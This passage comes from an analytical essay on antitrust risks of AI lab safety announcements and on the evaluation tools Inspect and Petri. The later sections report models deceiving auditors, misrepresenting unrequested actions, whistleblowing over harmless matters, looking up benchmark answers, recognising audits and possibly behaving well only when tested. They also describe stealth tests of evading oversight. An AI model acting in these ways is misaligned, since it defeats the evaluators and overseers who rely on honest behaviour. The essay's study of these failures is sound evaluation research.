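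Six years later, in *Petroleum Products* (1990), the Ninth Circuit considered public announcements that lacked that kind of reason. Several western states had accused oil companies of fixing petrol prices. The companies gave their dealers temporary discounts during price wars, and a company that wanted to end a price war would publicly announce that it was withdrawing its discount. The states had evidence that companies made these announcements hoping competitors would follow, and competitors often did. The public had little use for the information. The court held that a jury could infer an agreement from the announcements together with the pattern of price increases, and that announcing prices publicly does not make coordinating them legal.

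*Petroleum Products* binds the judge in *Buist*, who sits in the Ninth Circuit. It helps the plaintiffs by recognizing that companies can conspire in public. But the states in that case had already obtained testimony and company documents about the purpose of the announcements, while the *Buist* plaintiffs have only the statements. Amodei's essay also had an audience beyond Anthropic's competitors, since voters, legislators and customers have an interest in whether the head of an AI company thinks the industry is moving too fast.

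In 1992 the Department of Justice alleged that airlines were negotiating fares through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributed their fares by computer to travel agents and other airlines. An airline could file a higher fare to take effect in two weeks, see whether the others filed the same fare, and withdraw it before selling a ticket if they did not. It could also attach codes linking one fare to another, to signal that it would stop discounting on one route if a competitor stopped on a different one. The airlines settled in stages by 1994, without a judgment on the allegations, and accepted limits on announcing fares in advance.

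These messages were useful for negotiating because they cost the airline almost nothing to send and didn't commit it to anything. Passengers could neither buy the future fare nor rely on it. A lab sends a similar message when it announces a slowdown it can quietly abandon, but a lab that cancels a product launch has already given something up.

A more recent airline case involved wording closer to what AI labs use. In October 2008 an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive about charging for a passenger's first checked bag. He replied that AirTran had the system ready but was holding back mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had not introduced a fee, and that AirTran would strongly consider one if Delta did. Within weeks both airlines announced a $15 fee, starting on the same day. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge allowed the case to proceed. The airlines won in 2017,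 and an appeals court agreed the following year. Delta could show that it had its own reasons for the fee, including its merger with Northwest, which already charged for bags. But the airlines had spent years in litigation, partly because of a few remarks to investors.

### Invitations that nobody accepts

Section 1 requires an agreement, so it does not cover a proposal that a competitor ignores. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff, told him to raise his fares by 20% and promised to do the same the next morning. The head of Braniff recorded the call and did not raise his fares. An appeals court held in 1984 that the proposal could still be attempted monopolisation under Section 2, because the two airlines together dominated traffic at Dallas–Fort Worth. If two labs had a similar share of some market, a prosecutor could try the same argument.

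The Federal Trade Commission can bring a case more easily, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", which the commission interprets to include an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. Most of these cases have involved private invitations, but at least two involved statements made on calls with investors.

Valassis and News America were the only two major publishers of the coupon booklets that come with American newspapers, and they had been fighting a price war. In 2004 the head of Valassis said on an earnings call that the company would stop using lower prices to go after News America's customers if News America left Valassis's customers alone, and that the price war would otherwise resume. The commission accepted that companies have good reasons to discuss strategy with investors, but decided the investors had not needed this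 much detail. Valassis settled in 2006. In 2010 U-Haul settled a similar case, after its chairman said on an investor call that the company had raised its truck rental rates and would wait for its competitor Budget to follow.

Both companies settled without a trial, so no court has decided how far the commission can take this theory, though *Ethyl* suggests some limits. An order of this kind usually only forbids the company to repeat the conduct, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5. A lab that issued a public invitation would therefore face little financial risk from the commission alone. The risk would be greater if a competitor answered, because subscribers could then sue for treble damages.

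### The European approach to public announcements

The EU's ban on concerted practices, which the Court of Justice applied in *Eturas*, targets companies that knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Courts presume that a competitor that receives sensitive information and stays in business takes that information into account.

The European Commission applies this less strictly to public statements. In its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors, it accepts that a genuinely public announcement by one company generally does not amount to a concerted practice. Information is genuinely public if customers can get it as easily and cheaply as competitors can. A blog post would qualify, unlike a subscription database that only the largest firms can afford.

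The Commission adds, however, that if competitors follow one company's announcement with their own, and especially if they adjust their positions in response to one another, the exchange may be a way of reaching a common understanding. The sequence in *Buist* is quite similar: an essay, three replies within a day and a further statement two days later. The Commission also looks at whether an announcement helps customers. Competitors may learn a lot from a stated intention that the company can change at will, but customers cannot rely on it.

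The Commission used this reasoning against container shipping lines, which regularly announced price increases on their websites and in the trade press. The announcements gave the size of the increase but not the full price, and did not bind the companies, so customers could not use them to compare offers. In 2016 fourteen lines ended the investigation by promising to publish fuller prices and charge no more than those prices. But companies can win such cases. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), producers had announced their prices to customers each quarter, and the EU's Court of Justice found that the announcements did not by themselves break the law. It added that similar prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

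European law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The case did not involve signalling, since the carmakers had held technical meetings for years. But it shows that a European lab could not defend a common slowdown by arguing that nobody had discussed prices.

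### Three announcements about the same test

Suppose a lab writes a test that shows whether a model secretly sabotages code it has been asked to improve, and publishes the test for anyone to use. The lab could release the same software with any of three statements.

**"Here is our test"** shows competitors how the lab measures sabotage, but not what it will sell or when. Customers and outside researchers can use the information, so the lab has a good reason to publish it even if no competitor reads it. If a competitor replies that it will use the test too, the two labs have agreed at most on how to measure sabotage, and both can still release whatever they like. The statement is about as legally safe as a company can make, in both the US and Europe.

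**"We will not deploy models that fail it."** The lab is now telling competitors something about its future products. It still has good reasons to say this publicly, because business customers want to know what they are buying and regulators want to know what the lab considers dangerous. *Ethyl* protects a company that has such reasons. The promise also doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so competitors have no bargain to accept.

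The risk is nevertheless higher because the statement concerns output. If three other labs made the same promise with the same pass mark a week later, a plaintiff would have evidence of parallel restrictions on what customers can buy and would start looking for private contacts between the labs. As with a common classifier threshold, each lab could cite its own reasons for caution, unless someone found messages in which the labs had discussed the pass mark beforehand.

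**"We will hold back if others do"** is the statement that most resembles an offer. Competitors learn from it exactly what they have to do to get the lab to hold back, while customers learn very little because the lab's decision depends on its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission could call it an invitation to collude even if nobody replied. If a competitor did reply, a plaintiff could present the exchange as an agreement, much as the *Buist* plaintiffs have done.

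The condition also changes which choice is more profitable for a competitor. Suppose labs A and B each have a model that fails the test and would take three months to fix. Delaying saves a lab $20 million in computing costs, but if only one lab delays, $50 million of its business goes to the other. Compared with both launching on time, a lab that delays alone is $30 million worse off and its competitor is $50 million better off. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other, and each is $20 million better off.

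If A promises to delay whatever happens, B earns $50 million by launching and only $20 million by delaying, so on purely commercial grounds it launches. If A instead promises to delay only if B also delays, A will launch if B does, so B can't win A's customers by launching. B then gains nothing by launching and $20 million by delaying, so it delays. A's conditional promise has removed B's reason to compete, even though the two labs have never spoken privately.

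A conditional promise appeals to people worried about dangerous models because a lab can be careful without falling behind its competitors if it knows that they will be careful too. Some safety advocates see a coordinated pace as a benefit that no lab can provide alone. That same assurance about competitors makes the promise suspect under antitrust law. In the example, both labs gain while their customers wait three months for a better model, and a court applying *National Society of Professional Engineers* would probably not let the labs argue that the wait was good for the public.

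Real statements are often less clear than these three. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was promising to be careful, with an exception that depends on what competitors do. It did not ask anyone to do anything, and it can defend the statement as an honest warning to the public that its standards might change. But a competitor could read it as a statement that OpenAI will keep its safeguards as long as others keep theirs.

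A lab can avoid most of this risk by explaining its pass mark in terms of its own models and customers, leaving competitors out of the announcement, and not showing them a draft. If it believes a slowdown makes sense only when everyone joins, it can ask Congress to require every lab to hold back models that fail the test. *Noerr* protects that request even if the lab's competitors sign it, provided the labs do not also agree to hold back models in the meantime.

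## Inspect: a government test framework that many organisations adopted

On 10 May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, software it had written to test other organisations' models. The institute sells no AI models, so it has less reason than a lab to worry about what it announces alongside a safety test. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), it was the first state-backed body to lead the development of an AI safety testing platform and release it for wider use. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped that other safety institutes, research organisations and universities would build on Inspect.

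The institute chose the permissive MIT licence for Inspect. Later that year, Inspect's creator, the software engineer J.J. Allaire, wrote in *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) that the institute wanted to build trust and encourage wide participation, and that openness helped it influence "the standards and practices that other players in the market follow". Antitrust law had no obvious part in the institute's decision.

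### One evaluation from dataset to log

An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, gives a version of the Sally-Anne test as a small example. Psychologists use this test to find out whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs.

The dataset is a table in which each row has an input and a target. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The input ends by asking where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry". If the question were about Noah, the target would be "bucket", because he didn't see her move it.

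The solver turns each input into an answer. This one adds an instruction to reason step by step, sends the prompt to the model, and then asks the model to criticise and improve its own answer.

The scorer compares the answer with the target. A model might reply that Hannah will go to the pantry because she put the sweater there herself. This is correct but doesn't exactly match the target, "pantry", so the scorer uses a language model to check whether the reply contains the right fact. Inspect then calculates the share of rows the tested model got right.

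Finally, Inspect saves a log on the tester's own computer, with a summary and a record of each row. A tester who finds a surprising score can check the log to see whether the model gave a wrong answer or the grader misjudged a right one.

The evaluation takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and the tester can run it on a different company's model by changing the model's name in one command. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same structure. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text. Here the solver is an agent, a loop in which the model runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its commands away from the tester's other systems.

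### Who has adopted it, and for what

More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and its companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Inspect had about 50 contributors in 2024. This growth is a poor guide to how many organisations depend on the software, because a contributor may have fixed only a single line. Organisations that gave up their own frameworks for Inspect are better evidence of adoption.

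Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of samples on a framework it wrote itself. In November 2024, after trying Inspect for three months, it announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would switch. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it saw little sense in several teams each building a secure sandbox. It also expected to lose control over design decisions, wait longer for new features and possibly spend weeks converting its existing tests.

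UK AISI now quotes Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes. In the original post, Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to add. Apollo was relying on Inspect's developers as well as the software, and said they often answered complex questions within hours.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, had a framework called Vivaria. In August 2024, it published a comparison of Vivaria and Inspect, both then under active development (METR, 2024). METR has since stopped most new work on Vivaria and recommends Inspect for new projects (METR, *Vivaria*). It has also built Hawk, an open-source platform for running large evaluations, on top of Inspect.

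Governments use Inspect too. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used Inspect's built-in agent to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

It is harder to tell which AI developers use Inspect. The clearest statement comes from xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used Inspect to run Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and that Grok 4 solved 43% of them without guidance. The company does not mention Inspect for its other tests of that model. It used other software for the coding tests in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), including its own coding agent and outside evaluators' systems.

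Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* includes four of Google DeepMind's tests of stealth, which measure whether a model can reason about human oversight and get around it. Anyone can therefore run these tests on Inspect, but this doesn't prove that DeepMind tests its own unreleased models that way. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire mentioned that frontier labs had contributed code to the framework, but didn't name them. Secondary articles often list OpenAI and Anthropic as users, but usually cite nothing from either company about how it runs its release tests. The public evidence of adoption is much stronger for independent testers and governments than for the companies whose models they test.

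### How a free tool becomes a standard

Inspect is becoming a de facto standard, a tool that becomes the common one through adoption, without a standards body having chosen it. Each new user gives the next organisation a stronger reason to choose it.

The format matters most. If six organisations keep their tests in six different formats and each wants to run everyone else's, each has to convert five collections, for a total of 30 conversions. With a common format, they don't need to convert any. A seventh organisation that adopts that format can use all six collections immediately instead of converting them first. Apollo called Inspect a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

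Other companies' products can then spread Inspect's format further. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, introduced public leaderboards for benchmarks in 2026. A benchmark's creator describes it in a file that follows Inspect's format, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026).

Ready-made tests also attract users. UK AISI started Inspect Evals in 2024 with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire complained at the time that many organisations had written their own versions of the same benchmarks, which wasted work and meant that outsiders seldom reviewed the code. Agent tests had been especially slow to set up, and Inspect Evals reduced the setup to one command.

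People learn Inspect by contributing tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia Impact organised volunteers into groups of five to ten engineers, who spent five weeks converting published benchmarks to Inspect under a project manager. This added tests to the collection and gave the engineers experience useful to any employer that runs Inspect.

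In 2026 UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, which covers the rest of what a testing organisation needs. It has five layers. The first is Inspect, the test framework. The other four deal with isolating risky tests, managing and auditing researchers' calls to model providers, giving researchers computers and data, and running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. Organisations can adopt single parts or use the whole as a plan for "building their own AISI". An organisation that follows the whole plan will build everything else on Inspect, and replacing it later would take a lot of work.

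The licence lets anyone stop using Inspect at any time, so the main obstacle to switching is the work users must do themselves. Apollo expected to need weeks to convert its old tests to Inspect. After two more years of writing tests in Inspect, switching to another framework would presumably take longer.

None of this required the organisations to act together. Apollo and METR each switched for their own reasons, although Apollo publicly encouraged others to follow.

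### Why the same framework can give different scores

Inspect makes results easier to compare, but testers still choose many of the settings. CAISI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, both use Inspect to run SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model changes the code, and the project's own tests show whether the change works.

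CAISI uses Inspect's built-in agent and gives the model a budget of 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each problem, counted by a weighting formula. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a larger budget of two million tokens, plus twenty million more that the model has already processed and can reread with little computation. Epoch wrote its own agent, which reminds the model of its remaining budget after every step. Epoch also leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers.

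These choices noticeably affect scores. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent and budget. When Epoch upgraded its agent, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested the same models, their scores rose significantly. But Epoch calculates that leaving out the 16 problems would change one model's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 percentage points.

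Suppose two labs have equally capable models. Each model can solve 350 of the 500 problems within 500,000 tokens and another 40 if it may use two million. Lab A sets the lower limit and reports 70%, while lab B sets the higher one and reports 78%. Both labs ran Inspect correctly and reported accurate scores. On a coding benchmark, the lower limit makes lab A's model look worse than it is. On a test of hacking ability, the same limit would make the model look safer, so a lab has a commercial reason to set it low.

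Labs can get results that aren't comparable even if they all keep Inspect's default settings. According to the current version of UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, when a test needs a model as grader, the model being tested grades its own answers by default. Two labs testing different models with this default would therefore have different graders, and one may be more lenient. Labs that know about the problem can fix it by naming the same outside model as grader.

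Scores can also differ by chance. If lab A's model solves 380 of the 500 problems and lab B's solves 360, they score 76% and 72%. Abbas and colleagues describe two ways to judge such a gap. The simpler one uses only the totals. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 9.4 points, so the models may be equally good.

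The other method compares the models problem by problem. If both models solved the same 350 problems, A alone solved another 30, and B alone solved another 10, then the interval shrinks to between 1.5 and 6.5 points, and A's lead is probably real. This method is more precise because it removes the variation caused by differences in problem difficulty.

Inspect's logs contain the information this second method needs, but the labs have to share them. They can publish the logs for a coding benchmark. They are less likely to publish a record of how an unreleased model answered questions about biological weapons, and would probably have to exchange it under an agreement. Publishing the framework gives the labs a common format for their logs but doesn't ensure that they share them. It doesn't set a common token limit either, so somebody has to recommend one or the labs have to agree on it.

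Having one tester run all the models is often simpler. CAISI used the same agent and budgets throughout its DeepSeek evaluation and committed to a list of benchmarks in advance. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, DeepSeek's model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the gap at eight months.

### Shared bugs, shared blind spots and few maintainers

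Organisations that use the same framework are exposed to the same bugs. The UK AISI changelog for Inspect lists recent fixes for a function that left out some samples when reading logs, and for a fault that let an agent's commands bypass the recording of its actions. The second is worrying in a safety test because the tester relies on that record to see what the agent did. Still, a bug in a private framework may go unnoticed for years, while a popular framework has many users who might find the bug, and a single fix reaches everyone who updates.

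Shared tests are riskier than shared software, because a test can still be flawed after every bug in its software is fixed. CAISI read transcripts of Cybench, the benchmark that xAI used, and found that some models had solved challenges by looking up the answers online. Among OpenAI's models, it identified three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. In a single run of 40 challenges, each case adds 2.5 percentage points to the score without showing any hacking skill. Testers can prevent this by blocking internet access, as Epoch does for SWE-bench Verified, but those who simply run the test might never notice the problem.

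When the maintainers of Inspect Evals add a benchmark, they try to catch errors by running leading models on part of it and investigating if the scores differ from the original ones by more than 5%. Differences are fairly common, often because the benchmark's creators did not publish their exact settings. But the check only shows that the new version behaves like the original, and Abbas and colleagues complain that the originals are often buggy too. They also warn of an "evaluation monoculture", in which everybody measures the same abilities and overlooks others.

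CAISI's results show why testers should keep some tests private. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not released, they scored 44% and 78%. The tests measure different skills, so the results don't prove that DeepSeek had trained on public benchmarks, but anyone relying on the public test alone would have missed the much larger gap on the private one. It makes sense to share the framework widely but be more selective about sharing the tests.

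A few small organisations maintain all this. UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, and a London nonprofit called Generality Labs maintains Inspect Evals. In a funding proposal on Manifund, the maintainers explained that people who write benchmarks have little incentive to do the slow work of checking and testing their code. The maintainers' own time is also limited, and by November 2026 they accepted code only from people they had approved beforehand, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Everyone else could report a problem and upload a log as evidence.

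If the maintainers ran out of money or made bad decisions, users could copy the code and continue without them. METR already runs slightly modified copies on its own systems, according to the installation notes for Hawk by METR. But if many organisations did this and their copies diverged, they would lose some of the comparability that made a common framework attractive. Depending on UK AISI seems tolerable while it has public money and clearly needs the software itself. A lab that controlled the framework would also need it, but would have a reason to favour tests on which its own models do well.

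### When the publisher is a government

UK AISI doesn't compete with the labs, so its open licence, unlike a lab's, is not even formally an agreement between competitors. A plaintiff would have to treat it like the licences in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, and Inspect doesn't recommend prices or limit anyone's products.

Governments also have protections that companies lack. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was part of the federal government and so was not subject to antitrust law. The same reasoning would protect CAISI if it published a test. UK AISI would have to rely on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which generally protects foreign states from lawsuits in US courts but makes an exception for commercial activity. It could not be certain of immunity, because courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature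 rather than its purpose, and private companies publish software too. It would probably not need immunity, though, because an antitrust claim against it would lack a restraint of trade.

EU competition law applies only to "undertakings", which are bodies engaged in economic activity. In *Compass-Datenbank* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that Austria was not acting as an undertaking when it kept its public register of companies and gave people access to the data. Giving away test software for public safety is probably not an economic activity either, but a state body that started selling testing services might become subject to competition law.

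The labs that use the software don't share the government's immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. If UK AISI invited several labs to a meeting and they promised one another not to release any model that scored above 50% on an Inspect hacking test, a US court could treat the promise as an ordinary agreement between competitors. A law requiring each lab to hold back such a model would be different, because a lab that obeys it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals.

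The institute also has to be careful about sharing information between labs. A lab that downloads Inspect can keep its logs to itself, but UK AISI tests some labs' models before release and learns things their competitors don't know. If the institute told one lab how another planned to respond to a bad result, it could become the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and the labs would face a lawsuit even if the institute did not.

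## Petri: one lab's audit tool used by others

Unlike UK AISI, Anthropic has its own models to compare with the others it tests. In October 2025 it published Petri, an audit tool that runs on Inspect and tests models for misbehaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. The release included a comparison of 14 models from several developers, in which Anthropic's newest model did best.

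Others adopted Petri quickly. UK AISI had tried a version before the release, and the tool later became a major part of how the institute tests whether models would sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic. When others rely on an audit tool built by one lab, that lab can gain influence over how people judge its competitors. The tool may also become less useful as models learn to recognise it.

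### An audit from seed to score

Petri generates most of its test as it runs, whereas an Inspect test often consists of fixed questions with known answers. The researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed, and chooses three models to serve as auditor, target and judge. The auditor acts out the situation, the target responds, and the judge scores the transcript.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives an example in which the auditor plays a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it. The auditor tries to get the target to support irrational or destructive plans. It invents the person, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) and starts chatting. If the target objects, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. In other audits, it gives the target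 imaginary tools, such as an email account, and makes up the results when the target uses them.

An audit lasts up to 30 turns by default. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. This lets a researcher test a new idea in minutes without building a simulated company by hand.

Petri is better at discovering problems than at measuring how common they are. Anthropic published another tool, Bloom, which measures how often a single behaviour occurs by generating many scenarios about it. A researcher might use Petri to find that a model flatters distressed users, then use Bloom to estimate how often it does so.

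### The pilot and the second version

For the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on the 14 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15 for overall misaligned behaviour, slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. Four models from other developers, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's older GPT-4o, scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Outright deception of users was much rarer, and the worst model scored about 0.07.

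Anthropic called the results "very provisional", noting that 111 scenarios are too few to cover many unusual cases and that an audit is limited by the skill of the AI auditor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its first-place ranking harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported another weakness, that the judges are often versions of the models under test and may share their biases.

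The transcripts were probably more informative than the ranking. In one set of audits, the target model worked as an agent in a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that these models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

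Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. A Claude model and a GPT model each audited every target on every seed, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them to the user.

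Using three judges makes the scores less dependent on any one developer's model, but it doesn't treat all developers equally. If judges are slightly lenient toward models from their own developer, Claude, Gemini and GPT models each have one lenient judge, and Grok has none.

### How the choice of scenarios affects the ranking

There is no sign that Anthropic rigged its comparisons. It reported some results unflattering to its own models, including that recent Claude models voiced suspicion much more often than Gemini 3 Pro that they were being tested. But a lab that writes a test can unintentionally influence the ranking through its choice of scenarios.

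Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of scenarios about flattery and 30% of scenarios that tempt it to take drastic action, while model B's rates are the reverse. With 80 flattery scenarios and 20 of the other kind, A misbehaves in 14% of the audits and B in 26%. With 20 flattery scenarios and 80 of the other kind, the two results switch, although neither model has changed.

Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of seeds, and recommends using the scores to compare models. The example shows that even a comparison can depend on the mix when one score covers several kinds of behaviour. Reporting each behaviour separately helps, but someone still has to choose the scenarios for each one.

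It is hard to predict which way a lab's choices will tilt the results. Researchers tend to write scenarios about failures they have already seen, and they have seen most of those in their own company's models. That would make the company's models look worse, unless the company has since trained them to avoid those failures.

Publishing the seeds at least lets competitors check the audits. OpenAI could rerun them with a different mix of seeds or different judges and publish the results. Developers that dislike Anthropic's choices can also build their own framework. Google DeepMind researchers built a similar one, called Gram, for Gemini agents.

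### What the move to Meridian Labs changes

In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri's third version and handed its development to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic said this would help keep Petri independent of any lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Meridian now develops Petri with UK AISI's Red Team and decides which seeds and scoring dimensions come with it.

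Much of what Anthropic built is still in Petri, though. The roughly 170 seeds that now come with it are largely from Anthropic's collection. Kai Fronsdal, the first author of both earlier versions, now works with UK AISI and Meridian. In the documentation's main example, one Claude model audits GPT-5 mini and another judges the result. Users can easily choose other models, but many people copy the example when they try new software.

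Independence also depends on who provides the money and who can overrule the staff. J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, co-founded Meridian in 2025 as a 501(c)(3), a US charity that may not distribute profits to its owners or managers, according to *Joseph J. Allaire*. Such a charity can accept money from AI companies, and its public tax returns generally don't have to name its donors. Anthropic's announcement of the transfer included nothing about Meridian's funders or who sits on its board.

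Anthropic still supports research on the tool. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested ways to make Petri's audits more realistic. Anthropic provided most of the computing power, and one of its employees supervised the project together with a UK AISI researcher. The paper discloses both connections. Petri's improvement therefore still depends partly on a company whose models it tests, although this doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the findings.

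Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to outside software and data. Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, in December 2025. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it. The fund's governing board decides on budgets and new members, while MCP's maintainers control its technical development.

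Competitors therefore have a formal role in the body that hosts MCP. Anthropic announced no such role for them at Meridian. Without one, Petri's development is simpler under Section 1 because rivals don't have to meet or agree on anything, but OpenAI and Google have less assurance that nobody will change the tool to their disadvantage. They may also need that assurance more for Petri than for MCP, because a slightly unfair set of scenarios is hard to detect, while a company can easily tell if a change to MCP breaks its products.

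### When control of a standard becomes monopolisation

A tool can become a de facto standard, as Inspect has begun to do, and its publisher may then have power over everyone who depends on it. A publisher that gains or keeps a monopoly by excluding competitors violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act, and giving the tool away is not automatically a defence. In 2024 a federal judge held that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, which is free to its users.

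The most familiar way to abuse a standard is through patents. Suppose a lab publishes an audit method without mentioning that it has applied for a patent. At first, a competitor could use an equally good alternative for an extra $100,000. Two years later, the competitor has written hundreds of scenarios for the published method, and switching would cost $2 million. If the lab then reveals its patent, it can demand almost $2 million for a licence. Most of that price would reflect the competitor's dependence on the method rather than the value of the invention.

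*Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007) concerned a dispute of this type. A European standards body had included Qualcomm's patented technology in a standard for 3G phones after Qualcomm promised to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Broadcom, a competing chipmaker, alleged that the promise was a lie and that Qualcomm charged higher royalties to phone makers that used other companies' chips. The Third Circuit allowed the monopolisation claim to proceed, holding that a company can violate Section 2 by deliberately making such a false promise and breaking it after the standards body has relied on it. Qualcomm later agreed to pay Broadcom $891 million to settle this and other disputes.

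The Federal Trade Commission was less successful in *Rambus v. FTC* (2008). It had found that Rambus concealed its patent plans while taking part in a standards body for computer memory, then demanded royalties from manufacturers that followed the standard. The commission reasoned that if the body had known, it would have either chosen different technology or made Rambus promise reasonable royalties. The D.C. Circuit set the decision aside because the commission had not proved that the body would have chosen different technology. The court held that if the body would have chosen Rambus's technology anyway, the deception had only let Rambus charge more for a monopoly it would still have had, and that this was not monopolisation.

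That kind of proof would be even harder to find for a tool like Petri. No standards body chose it or relied on a promise about it. Many organisations adopted it separately, so a plaintiff would have to show that enough of them would have chosen a different tool if they had known the truth.

European law gives a plaintiff more grounds to sue, because it forbids a dominant firm from charging unfair prices as well as from excluding competitors. The European Commission also investigated Rambus, which agreed in 2009 to limit its royalties for five years.

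A permissive licence removes most of the opportunity for this kind of abuse. Anthropic published Petri under the MIT licence, which UK AISI also chose for Inspect, so nobody can later charge for the released versions. The licence doesn't mention patents, but lawyers commonly read its permission to use the software as covering any patents the publisher holds on it. The Apache licence grants patent rights explicitly, so it is safer for users on this point. A competitor that dislikes a new version can also keep developing an old one, which makes it difficult to argue that the publisher has any monopoly power.

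A competitor that copies Petri's code does not also get its reputation. If large customers started asking for official Petri scores, OpenAI could run a modified version with fairer scenarios, but it could not make those customers accept the results. A lab that used an unfair official test to win customers would probably face a false-advertising claim before a monopolisation claim, since courts seldom treat criticism of a rival's product as monopolisation. Anthropic reduced this risk by giving up control of the official version.

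Meridian itself could still face an antitrust claim, because the Sherman Act has no general exemption for nonprofits. Hydrolevel, the plaintiff in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor sat on the society's committee for the boiler safety code. He and the committee's chairman arranged for the society to issue a letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's did not meet the code, and the competitor's salespeople used the letter to win customers. The society gained nothing, but the Supreme Court held it liable because the committee members appeared to act on its behalf.

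The case was about a small group misusing a nonprofit's authority, which is also the most plausible way for Petri to become a legal problem. Meridian could protect itself with fairly little effort by publicly recording who proposed each default scenario and why Meridian accepted it.

### Audits that models recognise

Published test material can end up in the training data for new models. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes responded as if they were the deceptive AI in one of the company's research papers, because transcripts from the paper's experiments had entered the training data. Anthropic reported the problem in May 2025 and trained the behaviour away.

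Petri is harder to game than a list of questions and answers. The target never sees the seed, and the auditor writes a new conversation each time, so the model has no set answers to memorise. But a model can still learn what audits tend to look like. A developer could also run Petri thousands of times and train its model to get good scores from the judge, and the model might learn to behave well only in audits. Developers can do the same with their own private tests, but publishing Petri gave every developer one they didn't have to build.

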